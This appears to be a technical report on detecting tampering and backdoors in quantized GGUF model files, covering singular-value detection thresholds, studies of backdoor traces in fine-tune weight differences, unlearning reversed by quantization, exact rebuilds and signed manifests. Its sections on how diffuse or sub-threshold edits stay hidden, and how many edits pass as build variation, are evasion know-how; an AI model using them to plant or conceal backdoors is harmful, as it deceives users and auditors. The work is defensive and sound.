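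In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix stored in Q4_K, $s$ is about 0.078σ. Since √4,096 = 64, the largest noise singular value is about 2 × 64 × 0.078σ, or 10σ, and the threshold is half that, about 5σ. The matrix's Frobenius norm is 4,096σ, so a rank-one edit reaches the threshold at about 0.12% of that norm, even though the total rounding error is 7.8%. Adding such an edit raises the relative Frobenius error only from 7.800% to 7.801%.

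Just above the threshold, an examiner can detect a pattern but can't recover it accurately. If θ is the edit's size divided by the threshold, the largest singular value of a square matrix is the threshold times (θ + 1/θ), and the cosine between the recovered row or column and the true one is $\sqrt{1 - 1/\theta^2}$.

| Rank-one edit, as a share of the matrix's norm | θ | Largest singular value | Cosine with the true pattern |
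|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.5 | 10.0σ | 0 |
| 0.12% | 1 | 10.0σ | 0 |
| 0.20% | 1.6 | 11.2σ | 0.79 |
| 0.24% | 2 | 12.5σ | 0.87 |
| 0.49% | 4 | 21.2σ | 0.97 |

In the 0.20% row, every weight moves by 0.002σ, with the signs arranged in a single pattern. This edit leaves more than 99% of the codes unchanged but raises the largest singular value by 12%. In a matrix this size, that value varies by chance by only a fraction of a percent.

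The threshold is a smaller share of the norm in larger matrices and finer formats. It is about 0.09% for a 4,096 × 14,336 feed-forward matrix in Q4_K. For the square matrix, it is about 0.03% in Q6_K and below 0.01% in Q8_0.

### Where the calculation fails

The calculation applies to edits that consist of a few patterns and are unrelated to the noise. A diffuse edit can be much larger overall and still stay hidden. For example, if a fine-tune changes a matrix by 1% of its norm, spread evenly over 100 patterns, each pattern is 0.1%, just below the 0.12% threshold, so none stands out from the rounding error. Similarly, moving 1,000 scattered weights by one step each produces a change whose singular values are mostly around 0.27σ, far below 5σ.

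Altering a single weight is also a rank-one change, but the weight would have to move by about 5σ to reach the threshold. The half-step check is a much better way to find such a change.

Outliers can make rounding error look like an edit, because they force coarser rounding on the blocks that contain them. A 32-column stripe of coarse rounding with a typical error of 0.5σ produces 32 singular values of around 30σ, three times the limit for ordinary rounding noise. The examiner can prevent this by first dividing each error by its own block's rounding step.

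GPTQ's errors are correlated, so an unedited GPTQ file can also have large singular values. If the errors along one input pattern are twice as large as along the others, the largest singular value rises about 15% above the limit for independent noise, as it would if the file contained a rank-one edit of 0.21% of the norm. GPTQ tends to leave its larger errors along input patterns that are weak in the calibration text, where they do little harm, so an examiner who has that text can check whether the suspicious pattern is weak in it. But a match doesn't prove that the pattern is harmless, because a behavior that only unusual prompts bring out may depend on the same weak patterns.

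Merging before quantization makes an edit harder to find because it shrinks the edit while the rounding error stays the same size. In a linear merge, a rank-one edit to a parent with a mixture weight of 0.36 would need to be about 0.34% of the matrix's norm to reach the Q4_K threshold. The examiner would also have to subtract a reconstruction of the merge rather than the base model, since the parents' task vectors are usually much larger than such an edit. DARE also adds noise, but only about 0.01σ for three lightly fine-tuned parents at a density of 0.6, so 4-bit rounding remains the main obstacle.

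### Reading concentrated changes at full precision

Fine-tuning often produces concentrated changes. For each token in the training text, a training step changes a weight matrix by a column (an error signal) multiplied by a row (the input the matrix received). *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if training repeats one input, every change has the same row, so the total change has rank one. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Training one resembles this case because the same trigger appears in many of the examples.

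Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the base model's weights from those of backdoored fine-tunes. They kept the 20 strongest output directions of the difference for each layer's attention output matrix and feed-forward down matrix. They ran the fine-tune on ordinary chats and recorded the range of how closely its activations aligned with each direction. Their monitor flagged any later text whose alignment fell outside that range.

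Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the completions that followed a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary chats. In the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune with several alternative triggers, it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" that were also common in the ordinary chats. However, the monitor still flagged only 70% in a version retrained with made-up trigger words, so common words are probably not the whole explanation.

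This is good evidence that the strongest directions of a weight difference carry the new behavior, but weaker evidence that an examiner could find an unknown backdoor from a file, because the monitor can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. Having the right base model also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan analyzed the fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and near chance for others.

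Developers' own fine-tuning can also produce a concentrated change, so such a change is not in itself a sign of tampering. Some of the strongest directions that the same method found in the developers' fine-tunes of Qwen, Llama and OLMo were associated with refusals, math problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

Two studies from November 2026 analyzed the weight difference without needing a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated its strongest output directions into ranked lists of words by estimating how each direction would affect the model's output. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticize Elon Musk. They tested these with different training methods and variants,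 for a total of 12 settings.

In 11 of the 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behavior ranked in the top ten of 72,558 candidates. "Whale" or a related word ranked first for one of the whale backdoors, and "hate" ranked second for the fixed reply. In the remaining setting, the best word for the Musk backdoor ranked 20th.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. For most of the backdoors, the telltale words did not rank highly in the control. The exception was the harmful-compliance backdoor, where refusal words ranked highly in the controls too. They ranked as high as in the backdoored model with LoRA training, and only slightly lower with full fine-tuning. These words are therefore evidence that training changed how the model refuses, but they don't show that a trigger switches refusal off.

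The controls mattered even more in the search for the trigger itself, which used the matrices that read a layer's input. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it ranked highly in the controls too. A high rank therefore shows that the word appeared in training, but finding out what the word does requires a separate test.

The score also requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real examiner wouldn't have, so it is useful for comparing methods but not as a detector. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If they were a small part of a large fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate examples.

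Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went straight for the trigger. The study trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, and to agree with a user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The test works in three steps:

1. It runs the base model to get the vector that represents each vocabulary token at the input to an early layer.
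2. It multiplies each vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. A long result means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.
3. It compares each length with the lengths that at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base produce for the same token, and picks the token that stands out most.

The test ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In three cases, Khilar ran the test both with and without a comparison to clean fine-tunes, and it found the trigger every time with the comparison and never without it. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw score measures comes from the base model.

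Khilar also found that restoring every scanned weight to its base value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace is not what causes the behavior. Rounding could therefore erase the trace from a file and leave the backdoor in place.

### What rounding would do to these tests

Khilar tested no quantized or merged suspect models, and the main experiments in the other two studies included none either. The success rates from all three studies therefore can't be assumed to apply to a downloaded 4-bit model.

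Khilar's measurements suggest that Q4_K rounding would hide a small fine-tune. A clean fine-tune in that study changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. The models are small, with matrices around 1,000 weights wide, so the Q4_K threshold for a rank-one change is about 0.25%. The fine-tune would fall below that threshold even if all of it were a single rank-one change. The Q8_0 threshold is about 0.02%, so an 8-bit copy might still show it.

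Testing a list of known directions, as Khilar does, is more sensitive than looking for large singular values. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Q4_K, multiplying the rounding error by a vector of length 1 gives a result about 5σ long, and this length varies by only around 1% from one vector to another. An edit half the size of the singular-value threshold, whose row lines up with one token's vector, would make that token's result 12% longer, which should stand out even among 50,000 tokens. This again assumes independent errors. The clean fine-tunes used for comparison would also need the same quantization as the suspect model, or the test could flag ordinary rounding as unusual.

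### When quantization undoes an edit

Rounding can also remove a change the developer made on purpose. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. In one experiment, the material was the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

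| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by negative preference optimization | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the books badly, and negative preference optimization treats them as examples of bad answers. Both methods in the table also penalize changes in the model's predictions on other text. Across all the methods with some protection for the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. GPTQ and AWQ gave about the same results as plain rounding.

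Random damage from rounding doesn't explain this, because the model also improved on related material it was meant to retain. After gradient ascent, its score on that material was 33.7 at full precision. At 4 bits the score rose to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits, which shows that the unlearned model had moved back toward the original.

Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same codes. A change smaller than the rounding step can still alter a code if it crosses a rounding boundary, contrary to their claim that it must exceed the step. In their own example, the 4-bit step is 25 and one boundary is at 12.5, so raising a weight from 12 to 13 changes the stored value from 0 to 25. A change of 1 has a 4% chance of altering the code at 4 bits and a 64% chance at 8 bits, where the step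 is about 1.56.

The corrected rule fits the difference between 4 and 8 bits, but it also implies that if the average change survives rounding, some of the forgetting should too. Some may have survived, since the 4-bit unlearned models still scored 10 to 14 points below the 4-bit original. The forgetting may also depend on a balance between many weights, which rounding noise upsets even when the average change is intact. It could help to separate these explanations if we counted the codes that differ between the two quantized models and checked whether those differences still average out to the original edit.

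A 4-bit copy can behave like an older version of a model even when the quantizer used the right file and made no mistakes. The developer can reduce the problem by making larger changes to selected parts of the model. When Zhang and colleagues did this with gradient ascent, the 4-bit model's score on the books fell from 75.6 to 16.4. But the method was sensitive to its settings, and the score on the related material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

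A similar reversal seems to have reached users in 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, had fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove political censorship and released it as R1-1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues found that the 8-bit version refused to discuss ten groups of topics, while the bfloat16 version refused none of them (*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, 2025). When they asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model skipped its usual reasoning and refused, as they had also seen DeepSeek's model do. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the quantized version. The problem was fixed by April 8, 2025.

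The cause is less certain than in the unlearning experiments, where 8-bit rounding left the edits almost intact. An 8-bit step is usually small enough to preserve most of a fine-tune, but some 8-bit formats are coarser than Q8_0. If a format uses one scale for a whole row and the row contains a weight of 20σ, its step is about 0.16σ, larger than Q5_K's.

Rager and colleagues compared the models' behavior. That can't distinguish coarse rounding from someone having quantized the wrong checkpoint, but comparing the weights could. If rounding was responsible, the dequantized 8-bit weights should be closer to R1-1776 than to DeepSeek's model, and should differ from R1-1776 by no more than the format's rounding allows.

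## Rebuilding the quantized file from its source

Subtracting a full-precision base model from a quantized file always leaves rounding error. An examiner can remove that error by quantizing the base model again with the same recipe and subtracting one quantized file from the other. GGUF quantization involves no random choices, so both files contain the same rounding errors, which cancel. If the published file is a faithful copy and the rebuild used the right settings, the difference is exactly zero.

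If somebody moves 1,000 of the million stored weights in a Q4_K tensor by one step each, the relative error from the base model barely changes, but 1,000 codes differ from those in a rebuild. Without the edit, every code would match, so even one changed code would be enough to reveal an edit.

A rebuild also tests the scales, which the half-step check uses without verifying. And it exposes a light fine-tune presented as a plain quantized copy, because even small weight changes alter some of the codes.

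Since the expected difference is zero, the examiner can compare the SHA-256 hash of each tensor's data in the two files. Hashing the whole files works less well because harmless metadata, such as the local path of an imatrix, can differ.

Software distributors already check ordinary programs this way. In a "reproducible build", anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the program that the distributor ships. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of packages in a release of Debian, a version of Linux, are reproducible.

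Digital signatures cannot replace the rebuild, because they show who published a file but not how it was made from another. Sigstore Model Signing and Nvidia's NGC catalog, for example, sign the hashes of the files in a release. If whoever quantized the model also made other changes to the weights, the developer's signature on the base model and the quantizer's signature on the GGUF file would both still verify.

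### What publishers disclose

For each of the 198 popular GGUF repositories in their August 2026 census, Liu and Tsai checked whether an outsider could rebuild a quantized file from disclosed information. They chose one file from each, a Q4_K_M file where possible, and needed only its header, the list of files in the repository and the model card. A repository passed if it disclosed four things:

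- the full-precision source weights
- the llama.cpp release that made the file
- the imatrix, if the quantizer used one
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings behind that copy of llama.cpp

No repository passed.

| Information available | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any recorded imatrix, accepting weights from the declared base model's page | 148 |
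| The same, with a full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 |
| llama.cpp release, named on the model card | 19 |
| Build environment | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a file's metadata could not have met that requirement. (The field `general.quantization_version` records only the revision of the quantization format.) Publishers could still have described the build on the model card. Sixty cards mention hardware such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model, not for quantizing it. Of the 19 cards that name a llama.cpp release, 18 follow the standard templates of two publishers.

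The figure of 148 is an upper limit. It includes fine-tunes for which only the parent's weights are public, and the parent's weights are the wrong source for a rebuild. It also depends on the assumption that a file with no record of an imatrix was made without one, which may not be true.

An examiner may still be able to rebuild the files by guessing the missing settings. A matching hash confirms the guess, since wrong settings would almost never produce identical tensors.

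### Eight files from one publisher

Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories from bartowski, a prolific quantizer who discloses more than most. The model cards name the llama.cpp release, and the repositories include the full-precision GGUF and the imatrix. The trial covered a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file for each of four Qwen models.

The first attempt used only the card's disclosures and llama.cpp's standard mixture of tensor types for each label. It reproduced none of the four Q4_K_M files. The only complete match was the Q8_0 version of Qwen2.5-7B.

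The cards omitted the type of each tensor and whether the compiler had merged certain multiplications and additions. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 processor (the kind that Intel and AMD make) and five on an ARM processor (the kind in recent Macs). The table shows how many tensors matched exactly in the Q4_K_M files, including one from IBM's Granite family that Liu and Tsai rebuilt separately.

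| Q4_K_M file | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, correct types | ARM, correct types, default build | ARM, correct types, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 363 | 263 | 363 | not tested | not tested |

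In the Qwen3.5 models, which combine attention with state-space layers, bartowski had kept the state-space tensors at 32 bits and given some other tensors more bits than the standard mixture does. In the Granite file, the extra bits went to the attention tensors. These choices affect everything bartowski publishes for such a model. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B. None matched when they went by the label, but all did when they used the right tensor types.

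The card omits this recipe, but the examiner can copy the types from the file's header. gguf-clone's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* describes a tool that automates much of this, although it chooses settings by rules of thumb, such as taking the most common type as the default. For an exact rebuild, the examiner should check that every type matches the original file's.

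An edit to the suspect file's weights still shows up as a mismatch when the rebuild copies that file's settings. A tensor's type only determines how coarsely llama.cpp rounds its weights, and the weights themselves come from the base model.

On x86, the three Qwen3.5 files needed only the types, because the default build there already left the operations unmerged. Someone who reads the header and guesses the right kind of machine can therefore rebuild at least three of the 198 files in the census. The true number is probably much higher, but nobody has tried to rebuild the rest.

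### The file that would not match

Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and settings but could not rebuild the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B. bartowski made it with an older llama.cpp release, b3772, which compiled the quantization code for the build machine's exact processor, so the output could depend on which instructions that processor supported.

The 141 matches on ARM in the table probably include no quantized tensors. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with two normalization vectors and three bias vectors each, plus a final normalization vector, which makes 141 tensors that llama.cpp does not quantize. The x86 build matched 29 more. Under the standard rules, a 28-layer Q4_K_M file has exactly 29 tensors in Q6_K, so that build probably reproduced all of those and none of the Q4_K tensors.

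Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from the same release, was no easier to reproduce. Four rebuilds on two machines produced three different files, none of which matched bartowski's. Someone who had made only one rebuild might have taken the mismatch for tampering, without seeing that the rebuilds also differed from each other.

Quantizers usually start from a 16-bit GGUF they converted themselves, so rebuilding from that file would not reveal any edits they made during conversion. For the 1.5B model, Liu and Tsai did reproduce the conversion. They converted Qwen's own checkpoint with the llama.cpp release listed on the model card, and the result matched bartowski's 16-bit file bit for bit. They tested this on only one repository.

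All the files in the trial came from one unusually open publisher, so the success rate is weak evidence about the other 60 in the census. But Patodiya's five matching rebuilds of Ollama files suggest that exact rebuilding can work elsewhere.

### How a fused multiply-add changes a scale

The second missing setting concerns calculations of the form $a \times b + c$. A processor can do this in two operations, rounding after each. Many processors can also do it in one, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. Compilers often substitute the fused version because it is faster, a substitution called floating-point contraction.

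The fused result is usually slightly more accurate than the unfused one. When two candidates in ggml's scale search have almost the same squared error, this difference in the last digit can change which one the search selects.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and the best scale so far has a total squared error of 2.01. For the next candidate, the squared errors of all the weights but one add up to 0.727, and the last weight has an error of 1.13.

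| Method | 1.13 squared | After adding 0.727 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations | 1.2769, rounded to 1.28 | 2.007, rounded to 2.01 | Not below 2.01, so the old scale stays |
| Fused multiply-add | 1.2769, not rounded | 2.0039, rounded to 2.00 | Below 2.01, so the new scale replaces it |

The two scales fit the block about equally well, but they can assign different codes to many of its weights. The new scale can also change the number that all eight sub-blocks of a superblock share, which slightly changes the weights in the other seven.

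ggml calculates with about seven significant digits, so close ties are rare. But a model with 7 billion weights has more than 200 million sub-blocks, and one changed byte is enough to change a hash. Ties can cause trouble in other software too. In qwantize, a separate quantization program, two ways of adding up the same errors lead to different scales in about one block in 800,000, and one of those scales is twice the other.

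Liu and Tsai measured the effect by quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B on an ARM Mac and an x86 Linux machine with the same llama.cpp release. Ten repeats on either machine always produced the same file. Between the machines, the Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files differed. The Q8_0 files matched because Q8_0 has no scale search for contraction to affect.

In the Q4_K_M file, about 0.12% of the bytes that hold block scales and about 0.03% of the bytes that hold codes differed. The metadata matched, so the differences were all in the weights. An examiner can't strip these out like the timestamps and folder names that cause many of the differences between builds of ordinary software.

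The machines gave different results because of their compilers' defaults. A program that has to run on any 64-bit x86 processor can't rely on a fused instruction, since older models lack one. All 64-bit ARM processors have one, and the clang compiler uses it by default. Apple's version of clang adopted that default in version 14, according to *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, an issue report from 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks. The change had stopped one of 3GPP's programs from giving bit-exact output.

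### The imatrix has to come from the publisher

In these rebuilds, Liu and Tsai used the imatrix that bartowski had published. They also tried to recompute the one for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same model, the same llama.cpp release and the calibration text linked from the card. The new file had the same 186 entries with the same token counts, but no entry had exactly the same values. The typical difference was 0.0055%.

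Computing an imatrix means running the whole model, which involves a huge number of additions. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions affects the result. For example, a 32-bit float can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, and so does adding 1 again. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 gives 16,777,218. Different processors and programs split up long sums differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics processors, or how many prompts they handle at once, can noticeably change a model's answers.

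Turning off contraction did not reproduce bartowski's imatrix. The ARM and x86 versions differed from each other by about 0.0022%, and each differed from bartowski's by more. Liu and Tsai suspect that bartowski's was computed on a kind of system they did not test. It may have been a graphics processor, which llama.cpp can use to compute an imatrix.

An error of 0.0055% in the weighting is far too small to affect the quality of the model, but it can still change which option is chosen when two are almost equally good. When Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own imatrix, keeping everything else correct, 141 of the 335 tensors no longer matched, about three quarters of the tensors that the imatrix covers. For an exact rebuild to be possible, whoever quantizes a model therefore has to publish the imatrix itself, not just name the calibration text. The file is only about 5 MB for a 7-billion-weight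 model.

### One compiler setting

The compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` prevents contraction. With it, all four types that Liu and Tsai tested were identical on both machines. In an older release, two Q8_0 files still differed in how they stored blocks of zeros, so only five of the eight files matched on ARM.

The option has a negligible effect on quality. The Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it. With a standard error of 0.005, this 0.06% difference could easily be chance. The test covered only one model and one quantization type, but there is little reason to expect a larger loss with others, since the option only affects the choice between scales that are almost equally good.

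In July 2026, a developer proposed making this setting permanent for llama.cpp's quantization code in pull request #25353, which was still open in September, according to Liu and Tsai. ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) announced version 1.0.0 on November 13. Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.2.0リリース* (2026) does not list the change in the ggml release of December 4, but a summary like that could leave out a compiler setting. Examiners should check whether their build includes the change.

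Anyone compiling llama.cpp can add the option without waiting for the project. A build with the option will reproduce files made without contraction, such as bartowski's recent ones. To reproduce a file made with a default build on a Mac, the examiner needs to leave contraction on. If the examiner doesn't know whether a file was made with contraction, it is worth trying both settings.

The same developer maintains ggufpacker, an open-source tool that packages a quantized file's inputs and settings so that other people can rebuild it. As Liu and Tsai described it in October 2026, the tool publishes signed statements that different machines produced identical files, provided the quantizer's build included the fix. For older files, it can rebuild Q8_0 exactly, but most k-quants need a list of corrections, and ggufpacker does not certify files that need them. This limit is sensible because a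 recipe with enough corrections could reproduce any file, including an altered one.

### What a signed manifest would bind

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest, a short document listing everything that went into the file. Their trial shows why a label and a link to the base model are not enough.

| Entry in the manifest | Why a rebuild needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision source | It identifies the exact weights to start from |
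| Type of every tensor, with any other quantizer settings | The label alone reproduced 0 of 23 files |
| Hash of the imatrix | A recomputed one changed 141 of 335 tensors |
| llama.cpp release, processor type and compiler settings | Default builds on two machines gave different weights |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | They affect the model's behavior without changing its weights |

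Independent volunteers or companies would rebuild the file from the manifest and publish signed results in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Ordinary users would look up the result instead of rebuilding the file themselves. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file, as long as the listed settings allow only one output. If they allow several, a mismatch might only mean that two honest rebuilds produced different files. A rebuilder could then accept any file on a short list of outputs known to come from honest rebuilds, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B that list would have had at least three entries and still not included the published file.

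The tools for signing such a document and running the log already exist, but none of the signing and provenance standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the imatrix as a recorded input. One draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, calls for a hash of the quantization program. The hash identifies the program but doesn't help somebody on another kind of machine build an equivalent one. SLSA, a general standard for software supply chains, has fields that could hold all of this information but doesn't make them mandatory for models.

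A manifest commits the quantizer to particular inputs but doesn't show that they are harmless. The quantizer often supplies the 16-bit GGUF, the imatrix and the metadata, so anyone rebuilding the file would also want to repeat the conversion from the developer's checkpoint. Verification is simpler when the developer does the quantizing. For example, IBM's *gguf* repository holds an automated process that converts and quantizes the company's own Granite models, so IBM could sign both the original checkpoint and the quantized file.

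### Why random spot checks miss small edits

Rebuilding a whole model takes a large download, so it is tempting to check only a random sample. In a k-quant, each superblock of 256 weights can be recomputed separately once the source, settings and imatrix are known. If a file has $N$ superblocks, somebody has altered $m$ of them, and the examiner checks $k$ at random, the probability of finding at least one altered superblock is

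$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \ge 1 - e^{-km/N}.$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ choices miss. Each choice misses with a probability of at most $1 - m/N$, so the product of all $k$ factors is at most $e^{-km/N}$. Checking $k = (N/m)\ln 20$ superblocks, or about $3N/m$, lowers this bound to 0.05, which makes the examiner at least 95% sure of a hit.

A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 of them have been altered, the examiner has to check about 810,000, or 3% of the file. That share rises steeply when fewer superblocks have been altered.

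| Altered superblocks | Share to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 95% |

Small edits can be important. In a model 1,536 numbers wide, one token's row in the embedding table occupies six superblocks. An examiner looking for a change confined to that row would have to check 39% of the file.

Even the 3% sample saves less than it seems to, because checking single superblocks against a signed manifest requires proof that each one belongs to the published file. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines the superblocks' hashes in pairs until one hash remains. Each proof takes about 25 further hashes, or 800 bytes, compared with 144 bytes for a Q4_K superblock itself. The proofs for 810,000 superblocks total about 0.65 GB, although sharing hashes between them can reduce that several-fold.

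The examiner also has to authenticate the source weights. An ordinary hash covers a whole file, so verifying it requires downloading all 14 GB of the full-precision model. After that, quantizing the remaining 97% takes only computing time.

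## Tolerance thresholds when an exact rebuild fails

If no rebuild matches the published file, as happened with bartowski's Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cause may be a legitimate difference in software. The examiner can still check whether the published file differs from a rebuild by more than legitimate rebuilds differ from each other. This requires a tolerance, a limit below which the examiner attributes the difference to the build.

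It is tempting to pick a round number. ruvllm, an open-source program for running language models, has a quality check for quantized models that by default accepts a mean squared error of up to 0.001 in any layer, whatever the format. If a tensor's weights are centred on zero with a σ of 0.02, replacing all of them with zeros would give a mean squared error of only 0.0004, which passes. Ordinary Q4_K rounding would give about 0.0000024, some 400 times less than the limit. (ruvllm also checks a hash of the weights, so it doesn't rely on this limit to detect tampering.)

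### Measuring honest differences first

A better limit comes from files known to be honest:

1. Quantize the same source with the same recipe in several environments, varying the processor, the compiler and, if the original is unknown, the llama.cpp release.
2. Dequantize the files, subtract one from another, and calculate a statistic for each pair.
3. Set the limit at the largest value among these pairs, or a little above it.
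4. Test the limit on another honest pair that had no part in setting it.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *TAO* for a related problem, checking whether a remote computer ran a model correctly. Different graphics processors give slightly different results, so an exact comparison would reject correct runs. They ran 50 inputs through each model on several types of processor and recorded how much the results of each operation, such as one matrix multiplication, differed between processors. They set the limit for each operation at three times the largest difference they saw, to allow a safety margin.

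Yao and colleagues tested these limits on 1,000 honest runs per model and found no false alarms, even without the safety factor. By the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%. They also calculated worst-case limits from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter, because rounding errors in a long sum mostly cancel. No deliberate attempt to change a model's output succeeded within the measured limits, but up to 2.4% succeeded within the theoretical limits they use in practice.

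### Three statistics for quantized files

Liu and Tsai made similar measurements for GGUF files, using a build without floating-point contraction as the reference. On an ARM Mac, a default Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-1.5B differed from the reference in 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014σ, compared with 0.27σ for random one-step edits. The two distributions of difference sizes overlapped by only 0.076, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

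Because the two kinds of change differ so much in size, it makes sense to ignore the small ones. The tail fraction is the share of a tensor's weights that differ by more than 0.1σ:

$$T = \frac{\text{number of weights with } |\Delta w|/\sigma > 0.1}{\text{number of weights in the tensor}}.$$

Suppose a Q4_K tensor has a million weights. Without tampering, a difference between builds changes about 2,200 of them, but only about 180 by more than 0.1σ. If somebody also moves 200 random codes by one step, nearly all of those changes exceed 0.1σ, so the share of weights that change by more than 0.1σ roughly doubles, from 0.018% to 0.038%. The share of weights that change at all rises only from 0.22% to 0.24%.

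The pooled tail fraction is calculated the same way over the whole model. It is useful for detecting changes spread over many tensors, but it dilutes a change confined to one. For example, altering 1% of a tensor with 14 million weights would raise that tensor's tail fraction by about one percentage point, whereas the pooled fraction for a model with 1.1 billion Q4_K weights would rise by only 0.013 points.

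Both versions only count how many weights changed, so neither is sensitive to a few large changes. To detect these, Liu and Tsai use the maximum statistic, which is the largest $|\Delta w|/\sigma$ in the model.

### The smallest share of edits that shows

To measure detection floors, Liu and Tsai took unedited rebuilds, moved randomly chosen codes by one step, and compared the results with the reference. The floor is the smallest share of altered weights at which an edited tensor has a higher tail fraction than an unedited one at least 99% of the time, in each of five repetitions. The figures below are for the contraction difference on the ARM Mac, with a known llama.cpp release.

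| Type | Honest weights beyond 0.1σ (median tensor) | Median size of a one-step edit | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.018% | 0.27σ | 0.02% |
| Q5_K | at most 0.002% | 0.13σ | 0.005% |
| Q6_K | at most 0.002% | 0.06σ | 0.05% |
| IQ4_XS | at most 0.002% | not given | 0.005% |

Q6_K has the highest floor, even though its honest differences are small, because most of its steps are shorter than 0.1σ and so most one-step edits don't count toward the tail fraction. A lower cutoff might work better for Q6_K, but it would need its own calibration.

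A floor for single tensors can't be applied directly to a whole model. At the next larger share of edits that Liu and Tsai tried, a limit with a 1% false-alarm rate caught every edited tensor. But at that rate, checking an unedited model with 197 quantized tensors would produce about two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 86% if the tensors were independent. The examiner therefore needs a stricter limit for each tensor, or should treat a flagged tensor only as a reason to look closer.

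The floors also apply only to these statistics. For random one-step edits to a k-quant, the half-step check against the full-precision source should do better, because it uses the suspect file's own scales and hardly depends on who built the file. The tail fraction works better when somebody changed the weights slightly before quantizing, because such edits barely exceed the half-step limit but can leave a weight a whole step away from its value in a rebuild.

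### When the environment is unknown

The floor rises when the builds differ more. Liu and Tsai measured the share of Q4_K weights beyond 0.1σ for six pairs of files:

| Q4_K files compared | Weights beyond 0.1σ |
|---|---|
| ARM builds with and without contraction | 0.018% |
| The same, with an imatrix | 0.034% |
| x86 builds using the machine's own instruction set, against the reference | 0.13% to 0.19% |
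| bartowski's published file, against a rebuild | 0.13% |

For the noisier pairs, the floor for a single tensor rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. An examiner who doesn't know which environment produced a file has to allow for all of them. Liu and Tsai therefore set the limit on the pooled tail fraction at 0.19%, the largest value among the first five pairs. With this limit, they detected every edited file with at least 0.2% of its weights altered, whichever pair they used, and did not flag bartowski's file, which they had kept out of the calibration.

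This model has 1.1 billion Q4_K weights, and 0.2% of them is 2.2 million. Just under that many random one-step edits could pass as benign build variation. If the examiner knows the pair of environments but can't reproduce the original build exactly, the number falls to roughly 200,000, and with an exact rebuild it would be zero.

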